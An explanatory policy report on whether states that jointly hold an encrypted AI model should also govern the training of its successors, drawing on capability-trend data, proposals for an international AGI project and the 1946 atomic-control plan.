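# Extending shared custody of an AI model to the training of its successors

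## What shared custody of an AI model covers

Shared custody of an AI model is an arrangement in which several parties hold a model and none of them can run, change or release it alone. For example, nine countries could each keep one part of an encrypted model that nobody can decrypt until six of them agree. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes this, only "if technically feasible", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine countries are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and the encryption is meant to guard against the United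 States taking over the data centres and keeping the model for itself.

Shared custody covers one model. Developers keep training new ones, and a state that cannot use the shared model on its own may still be able to train a better one by itself. In the rest of this report, a successor is any model that matches or exceeds the jointly held one, however its developer made it.

### Weights, training and thresholds

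A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever the user types in. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model or alter it. Custody of a model is therefore mostly custody of a file that is easy to copy, and it is very hard to recover the copies once others have them.

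The weights come from a training run, a long computation that starts from random numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), compares the prediction with the real token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about the world but follows instructions poorly. In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as repairing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training can make a model much more capable, and it has no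 natural end. A developer can return to the same weights a year later and train them further, so the model that nine states lock away can also be the starting point for a new one.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the program works out the corrections. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and N then counts only that part.) One trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens give roughly 10^26 FLOP. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit for outside training runs ten times higher, at 10^27. If 100,000 chips each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations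 a second, they would reach that limit in about 290 days. FLOP measures what goes into a model, however, and two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability.

Threshold control requires the consent of at least k of n holders for an action, and cryptography or hardware enforces the rule. For the nine states, k is 6 and n is 9. Five states that conspire get nothing usable, and any four can block decryption by refusing. The model survives the loss of three parts, but if four states lose theirs, nobody can ever decrypt it again. A higher k makes misuse harder but deadlock easier. If all nine states had to consent, one refusal or one lost part would be enough to prevent decryption. Each state counts equally, so any six of the other eight could decrypt the model without the United States, however large the American share of the project.

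Different actions can require different numbers of parties to agree. MacAskill also wants kill switches in the project's data centres, with access for the leaders of all nine founding states. If each leader can use the switches alone, one state can stop a computation that six had to approve.

### The powers that custody can share

Anyone with a decrypted copy of the weights can do anything with it, so a single vote to decrypt grants several powers at once, unless the weights stay inside a facility that carries out the approved operation and releases only the result. If an agreement covered only "access", the holders would be left arguing about which power they had granted.

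Running the model means giving it an input and computing the output. Holders can divide this power by use, for example by permitting medical research and refusing cyber operations, or by member, with a quota of queries for each. Selling access over the internet also counts as running the model, since customers send queries and the weights stay where they are.

Modifying the model means changing its weights, usually through more post-training. This can take very little computation compared with the original training run. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can weaken a model's refusals to help with weapons, or tilt its advice toward one government. A holder allowed to modify the model without the others' consent could in effect replace the model they agreed to share. MacAskill's draft treaty accordingly treats constraints on the model's values as a major decision, which requires a two-thirds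 majority, and suggests that these constraints should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

Releasing the model means publishing the weights or giving them to an outsider. The holders can't reverse a release with a later vote, because they can't recover the copies. Release also ends their joint control over the other powers, because anyone with the weights can run or retrain the model without their permission. An agreement might therefore require a simple majority to run the model but a larger one to release it.

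The remaining power is to use the model to build another. It is the hardest to hold jointly because a user exercises it by running the model. A member with permission to run the model for software work can have it write the code for a training run, design experiments, generate practice problems for another model or grade that model's answers. A request to repair code may look the same whether the code serves a tax office or a rival's training cluster. To control this power jointly, the holders would have to either inspect each member's requests, which members will resist when those requests involve their secrets, or ban whole fields of use.

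### Routes to a successor

A developer who wants a better model can train the held weights further, which saves the cost of pretraining. Shared custody prevents this unless six of the nine states consent to decrypt the weights, but only if no other copies exist. A training run saves its weights at intervals in files called checkpoints, and a company that built the model before the states took custody may still have some of them. A late checkpoint is nearly as good a starting point as the final model, so an agreement that covered only the final weights would block very little of this training.

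A developer can also train a model on the held model's outputs, a method known as distillation. The developer collects a large number of questions and the held model's answers, then trains a second model to produce similar answers, without needing the held model's weights. Custody limits this in part, because the holders decide who may run the model and how often, and they can hide the intermediate reasoning that makes answers most useful for training. But any worthwhile use of the model produces text that leaves the facility. If a developer needed a million answers, a ministry with 50,000 staff would generate that many after twenty questions per person, and the traffic need not look unusual. Imitation alone tends to bring the second model toward the held model's level of ability and not far past it. A developer can get further by keeping only the answers that pass a check and by adding its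 own reinforcement learning.

Shared custody does not prevent anyone from training a new model from scratch. That requires chips, data, electricity and skilled people, none of which are held in custody. A company in one of the nine member states could do it, and so could a state that never joined. Newer models could then surpass the protected one even if its encryption still worked perfectly. MacAskill's draft addresses this with a separate promise that member states may train models above the 10^27 FLOP limit only with the joint project's approval and under its oversight. That promise covers training anywhere, and the states could make or break it without touching the encrypted weights.

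In practice a developer can mix these routes. A new pretraining run may include text that an older model wrote, and the engineers may have used the older model to write their code. It would then be hard to say whether the new model descends from the held model. Defining a successor by what it can do avoids this question but requires measuring ability.

### The question that follows

If custody of the weights leaves new training runs untouched, the holders must decide whether to govern those runs as well, and if so how. Proposals divide into four answers:

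- The holders create one joint developer with the sole right to train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached), so that each successor starts out in joint hands.
- Several developers go on working, and each needs a permit from a joint body before it begins a large training run.
- Nobody trains a successor until developers have met agreed conditions, for instance by showing that people can keep such a model under control.
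- Development stays outside joint control, under national law and competition, whatever the states do with a model they already share.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No group of states holds a frontier model in this way. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have begun to talk about AI risks, but their talks concern a much smaller matter than shared custody.

China's commerce ministry said on September 24, 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that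 bear on national security.

Two agreements followed during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The second is a channel between the governments for incidents, a term the fact sheet does not define. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two items but keeps the term "artificial intelligence" and gives November as the date of the next round of the dialogue.

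Neither item covers the custody of a model or the training of its successors, and American officials have tried to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The Chinese side appears to want somewhat more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published before the November round by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed realistic next steps that included a common classification of AI risks and rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly. Even those rules would mostly apply after a model had gone wrong. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*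 (2026). That comes closer to the training of new models, but it still gives neither government a say in what the other trains.

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for it or said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third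 Summit* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the November exchange. However, five days after the meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still listed the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

Wider relations between the United States and China show little sign of a move toward joint control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI, according to Roytburg. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in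 Miami.

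## How fast a jointly held model falls behind

As other developers go on training, a jointly held model can lose three things: its lead, when somebody trains a better model; its exclusivity, when somebody outside the arrangement gets one just as good; and its usefulness, when the holders have little reason left to run it. A state that joined to stay ahead of a rival needs the lead, while one that joined to keep others from getting a dangerous ability needs exclusivity. A state with no AI developer of its own may be content with a model that is still useful.

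### A common scale for models

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, measures progress only for a short time. Nearly every model fails it at first, and a year or two later the best models all score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines over three dozen benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model needs scores on at least four of them, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*.

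Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a single number, C, describes how capable a model is, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score of model m on benchmark b is then

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Software then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch pins the scale to two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

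Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this step had gained 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. On their conversion, a year of progress at slightly under the current rate multiplies that length by about 7.6, and two years by about 58. They fitted the conversion to models from 2025 and earlier, so it is only a loose guide to later models.

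Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Epoch's trend line, based on records up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record. The new score is at the top of that range. It may be a one-off jump above an unchanged trend, or progress may have sped up. The comparison is slightly inexact because the trend line predates a new statistical method for the index, which Epoch announced on November 4 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

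A single number also hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on one involving images. A held model could fall behind in one field while still leading in another.

### How soon others catch up

The lead goes quickly. Epoch's data show thirteen records between September 12, 2024 and June 9, 2026, one every 53 days on average, and the longest wait was 104 days. Some of these records beat the last by less than a point, but holders who wanted the best model in the world would typically have had it for under two months. By November 17 the top two models on the index came from different companies: Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

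If states took custody of the best public model, its developer might already have a better one. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system that used a model Anthropic had not released and, by its third day, had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing.

According to Epoch AI, American developers have set every record for AI capability since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For each day, Epoch measured the lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal.

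That average covers the period up to about the start of 2026, and the gap has probably narrowed since. In July the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The nearest American record below that score dates from February 5 and the nearest above it from March 5, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Epoch's trend line gives 5.1 months. These estimates differ because companies release models in steps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst has to compare a model with the next one above, the next one below or a smooth line, and scaling01 prefers the line.

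Other observers see almost no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 outranked Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular ranking and cost 40% less. In April, the US government's AI testing centre still put the newest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, about eight months behind. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because when Kimi K3 appeared, a lag of about five months meant a difference of only five points on the index, which a user might hardly notice on everyday tasks.

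A lag behind one rival state matters less if anyone can download an equally good model. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points of progress would take nearly seven months, so the two figures agree only roughly. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the national lag and the open-weight lag are largely the same. Even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch concluded that a company could hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. The same should hold for a group of states.

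### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Followers catch up partly because each level of capability gets cheaper to train and to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gathers earlier estimates of how fast the cost of use has fallen. One group found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch estimated that the price per token for constant performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Much of the fall comes from newer models that reach an old score with less computation. The holders of a frozen model would miss that part of the saving and, except for savings from better chips, would go on paying the old price for an ability that others sold for a fraction of it.

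For training, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of computation. They model capability as

C = k × log F + b

where F is training FLOP, k is the gain from extra computation and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among record models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

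exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier needs 29 days for 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, about 2,800 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time.

The factor of six is very uncertain, because a small change in k alters it a great deal. Each LLaMA family gives a different answer:

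| Family used to estimate k | Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Average of the three | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least, though they found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, an assumption they lacked the data to test.

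On the central estimate, algorithmic progress would add about 0.3 units of capability a year (roughly 7 ECI points, or half the current pace) even if nobody used more computation. A cap on training computation would therefore not pause AI development, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### A model frozen at 174

Suppose nine states lock up a model in November 2026 that scores 174, and never change it. If the frontier gains 14 points a year from there, the best model elsewhere will score 202 in November 2028, 28 points above the held model. That is about the gap between the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. A rival seven months behind the frontier would reach 174 in June 2027. With the shortest lag on record it would do so in March 2027, and with the longest, in January 2028.

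The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant pace, that the rival stays the same distance behind, and that index points mean the same thing at higher levels. It also assumes that nobody steals the weights, since theft would end exclusivity at once. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the frontier keeps climbing at the usual rate from a score already six points above the trend. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump and the frontier returns to the earlier trend, the gap after two years would be about 22 points. A rival following that trend seven months behind would then need about twelve months to reach 174. If training computation stopped growing, algorithmic gains would still open a gap of about 14 points in two years.

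On any of these versions, the held model loses its lead within months and its exclusivity within about a year, unless the holders slow everyone else down. These periods are short even compared with ordinary administrative delays. A joint body that took four months to approve a successor would use up more than half of a seven-month lead.

### If AI speeds up AI research

These figures extend a trend that mostly reflects human research. Ho and colleagues note that AI systems could accelerate algorithmic progress by taking over part of the work. If this doubled the pace of capability gains for everyone, a rival eight points behind would reach 174 in about three and a half months, and the frozen model would trail the frontier by 56 points after two years. If the pace of algorithmic progress also doubled, the yearly gain in efficiency would rise from 6-fold to 36-fold, and the training cost of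 a fixed capability would fall as far in one year as it now does in two. If only the leading company sped up, the rival would still need seven months to reach 174, but by then the leader would be much further ahead of both the rival and the frozen model.

Ho and colleagues find that yearly gains in AI capabilities rose by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. Epoch AI looked for a similar break in four measures of capability in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, so it came from a new way of training rather than automated research. A second speedup may be starting. Linford reports that evaluators say Anthropic's pace has doubled, although one company's recent pace is weak evidence about the whole frontier.

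The holders would also learn of an acceleration late. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs in which the pace had not changed. If a rival needed only three and a half months to catch up, most of the held model's lead would be gone before the holders could be fairly sure that the pace had changed.

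### What a fixed model keeps

Usefulness declines more slowly than lead or exclusivity, because most work does not need the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the record-holder for long, complex or difficult tasks, but judges that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a lesser model from the same company. A ministry that uses the shared model to translate documents or check contracts could still do so in 2028. But the model would remain unable to do whatever it could not do when the states froze it. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The holders would have a strong reason to want a successor for the work that those models fail at.

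Holders can improve the service without changing the weights. They can give the model better tools, such as search or software that checks its answers, or let it spend more computation on each problem. Epoch's scores suggest that extra computation adds less than three months' worth of progress at the frontier. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which work longer on each answer, scored between 0.3 and 3 points above the ordinary versions, and frontier models gain 3 points in less than three months. Better tools may add more, but outsiders can give the same tools to newer models.

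More computation also lets the holders run more copies of the model. According to Epoch's November figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Holders who bought their share of the new hardware could serve far more users with the same model, though its answers would be no better.

A fixed model would also give all the members a shared baseline. They could study the same system for years, compare their findings and test newer models against it. New Zealand and the Netherlands, two of the nine states in MacAskill's sketch, would also have guaranteed access to a model that neither is likely to train alone. That access would be worth less once free models of equal ability appeared, but the model would still be useful as a baseline.

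A held model may stay dangerous after it loses its lead, because it does not become less able when others improve. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, in a controlled test by Epoch, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 did not need to be the best model to do this, and a model at 174 could presumably do more. Newer models may help defenders find and fix flaws sooner, which would reduce the danger over time. But this attack exploits the delay between writing a patch and installing it, which newer models would not remove by themselves.

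The holders might therefore have to guard the weights long after better models had appeared. Guarding them would protect much less once attackers could download an equally capable model, which would happen between March and June 2027 if open-weight models lag by the average amount.

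## The case for one joint developer with the sole right to train successors

States that froze a model in November 2026 would probably lose their lead within months and their exclusivity within about a year. They could prevent this by taking over training as well as custody, and by forbidding everyone else to train frontier models. The reasoning has four steps:

1. States share custody of a model so that no party holds superior AI alone.
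2. A party that trains a better model by itself holds superior AI alone, however well the others guard the shared one.
3. Inspectors cannot reliably stop this while each party is free to run its own large AI programme.
4. The holders must therefore be the only developer of frontier models.

American government advisers reasoned in much the same way about atomic energy in 1946, and several recent proposals for AI have the same structure.

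### From custody to monopoly

How much superiority matters depends on why a state joined. New Zealand might mainly want to use a good model, and would lose nothing if somebody else had a better one. But superiority is MacAskill's central worry. In the Forethought paper, he wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because that country could become a world dictatorship.

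How much better the successor is also matters. A rival whose model is less than a point better on the ECI gains little power over anyone. A successor defeats the purpose of custody when it lets its owner do something the others can't counter, such as automate most AI research and pull further ahead every month. Nobody knows how many points that would take, which is a reason to worry about every successor.

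Improved versions are less of a problem with nuclear weapons, because a state that can strike back after any attack gains little from better bombs. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If they are right, the holders need protection from later successors as much as from the first.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If inspection fails, the holders need a guarantee that nobody will overtake the joint model, but a monopoly is only one way to get it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes another, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state keeps its own developers, but a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme with missile strikes on data centres.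 This requires no joint institution, but each state would need good intelligence about its rivals' progress, which is roughly what inspectors would be trying to find out, and a wrong guess could start a war.

The holders could also agree to advance at the same pace under permits, or to all pause for a while. So the four steps don't prove that a monopoly is necessary. Its supporters have to show that it would work better than these alternatives, and their best evidence is still the 1946 analysis.

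### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how nations might control atomic energy together. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its expert on physics. They worked for more than seven weeks, and historians usually call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

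Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began, like most people at the time, with the idea that nations would promise not to build atomic bombs and international inspectors would check. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard, because most of the steps toward producing nuclear power are also steps toward building a bomb. A reactor built for electricity also makes plutonium, so an inspector who found one couldn't tell whether it was a violation without knowing what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

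They also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Good engineers would not want a job looking for bad faith. The host country would resent the inspectors, and industrial secrets would leak. Every government would suspect its neighbours of cheating, giving it a strong reason to cheat first.

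Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material in quantity, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. The consultants kept inspection but tried to make it simple enough to work. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and the consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Inspectors can find an operation that should not exist far more easily than they can find out whether a lawful one is being misused.

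Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to lead research. Atomic technology was changing quickly, and inspectors could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. An agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it policed, so the Authority had to be among the first to discover any new route to a bomb, even if that meant studying explosives itself. Research would also attract better staff than police work. By the same reasoning, states that only guarded an AI model would in time lose the ability to recognise a dangerous new one.

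The monopoly covered only raw materials, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and weapons. Nations and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, later, building power stations that used "denatured" fuel. The Authority would mix this fuel with other material so that nobody could make a bomb from it without a difficult separation. The consultants thought that about half of all atomic power might end up in national hands. If a state diverted the fuel from one such power station, it would need perhaps two or three years to make a small number of bombs, which would give other states time to react. The Authority would have to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work as the science advanced.

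A state could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think a United Nations guard could stop it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that, after a seizure, the other nations would have similar facilities of their own.

All of this required the United States to give up its lead sooner than it otherwise would. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing just the facts needed to negotiate might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five. A joint AI developer would raise the same difficulty, because it could hardly train the best models without the methods of today's leading companies.

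### How the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties, which the consultants had deliberately left out. Violators would face certain punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the plan was in force (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

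Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

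The commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The US Department of Energy dates the vote to December 31, but a *New York Herald Tribune* report datelined December 30, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, describes the vote as that day's news. The proposals still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

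Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* dates the start of Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb to August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up that bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each of which might have been enough.

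They also warn against drawing too much from a single case. The Baruch Plan is evidence that a rival with its own programme under way may refuse a joint monopoly, especially one that leaves the leader armed during the transition. Since nobody ever ran a joint monopoly, the case provides no evidence of how one would have performed.

Later events count against the design as well as the politics. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was more abundant than people had believed, and Summerscales judges that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Had the Authority existed, it would have lost its simplest signal within about ten years. This might not have greatly surprised the consultants, who had hoped for a plan that would hold for "the next decade or two".

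Instead, the world got the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites but has never owned the world's uranium. Its record is mixed. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and went on to build weapons. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Inspection, together with export controls and alliances, has worked much better than the consultants expected when they wrote that inspection offered "no prospect of security". Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay that applies this history to AI, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. That seems fair, though slowing the spread of a weapon is easier than making sure nobody gets ahead.

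### Chips in place of uranium

The 1946 plan depended on a material that every bomb required and few places supplied. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers in the world. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

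In other respects they are harder. Private companies own the chips and already use them for a great deal of lawful work, and the chips that run a model for customers can also train a new one. If a treaty banned frontier training outside the joint project but let cloud companies keep their clusters of 100,000 chips, a large cluster would not by itself be evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to find out what it was computing, which is the sort of question about purpose that the consultants had tried to eliminate. The 1946 argument therefore gives much less support to a monopoly on training alone than the monopoly's supporters might hope.

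To get the full benefit, the joint developer would have to own the large clusters, including those that only run models. That would mean taking over a working industry. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. They write that in the 1940s states controlled nuclear technology and its economic value was unclear, whereas private companies lead AI and firms around the world already depend on it.

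The safe amount of computing power also shrinks as algorithms improve. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, so smaller quantities were harmless, but a cluster that was too small to matter in 2026 might be large enough in 2028.

### Joint developers for AI

The clearest version of this idea for AI is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build AI limited to particular tasks, and the members would share the benefits of the consortium's work. The proposal leaves open how states would come to accept the moratorium and what rules would enforce it, which are the points on which the Baruch Plan failed.

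MacAskill's scheme in the Forethought paper is much more concrete. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after an organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The nine founders would invite other states and large companies to buy shares. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. He also leaves out Taiwan, the most important maker of advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join later.

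The project would contract one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they produced, so it would not need to build a new laboratory. In practice, the sole joint developer might be an existing company working for nine governments.

MacAskill favors the monopoly mainly because a developer with no close rival can slow down when AI systems begin to improve AI. He thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable. Such a developer can also hold back the most dangerous uses, and it has fewer copies of the weights to protect. He would accept a short monopoly, or one that exists in practice without legal backing. He is tentative about the idea. His doubts include bureaucracy and the concentration of power, and well-regulated private companies might do better on both.

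The scheme includes funding for successors from the start. The United States would take 52% of the shares, which also carry the votes, and the other founders would split 15%. All countries in good standing would share another 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, so that each sale could help finance the next training run. A state that wanted custody of only one model would have no use for these staged sales.

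Members would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. Countries that did not join could stay in good standing by stopping their own frontier training. In return, they would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. These terms might well persuade a country with no prospect of training a frontier model. They are less likely to persuade China, which could expect to develop its own products.

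MacAskill's answer to such a rival is to outspend it, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He wants the project to be "decisively ahead". The formula of Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of what the money would buy. With the same algorithms, ten times the computation adds

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39

units of capability, or about 9 ECI points. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so this is a lead of roughly eight months. Across the three LLaMA families it ranges from about five months to ten. A run three times larger would be worth a little under four months on the central estimate.

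Chinese developers were already about seven months behind on average. If the project also kept the whole American lead, it might be about fifteen months ahead of them, which is enough for the pause MacAskill has in mind. But the advantage from size lasts only as long as each new run is ten times larger than the rival's. MacAskill projects that, on current trends, the largest run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and governments may be unwilling to pay ten trillion. He would therefore like the project to start soon, even though the larger runs would bring AGI closer.

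The other founders have some means of getting the United States to agree. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold its lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. MacAskill stresses to American readers that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". But to China's leaders, a monopoly that the United States largely controlled would look like superior AI in the hands of one party, and Molotov's objection of 1946 would apply with little change. Shared custody protects the monopoly's members from one another, but it doesn't protect outsiders and may give them a reason to race.

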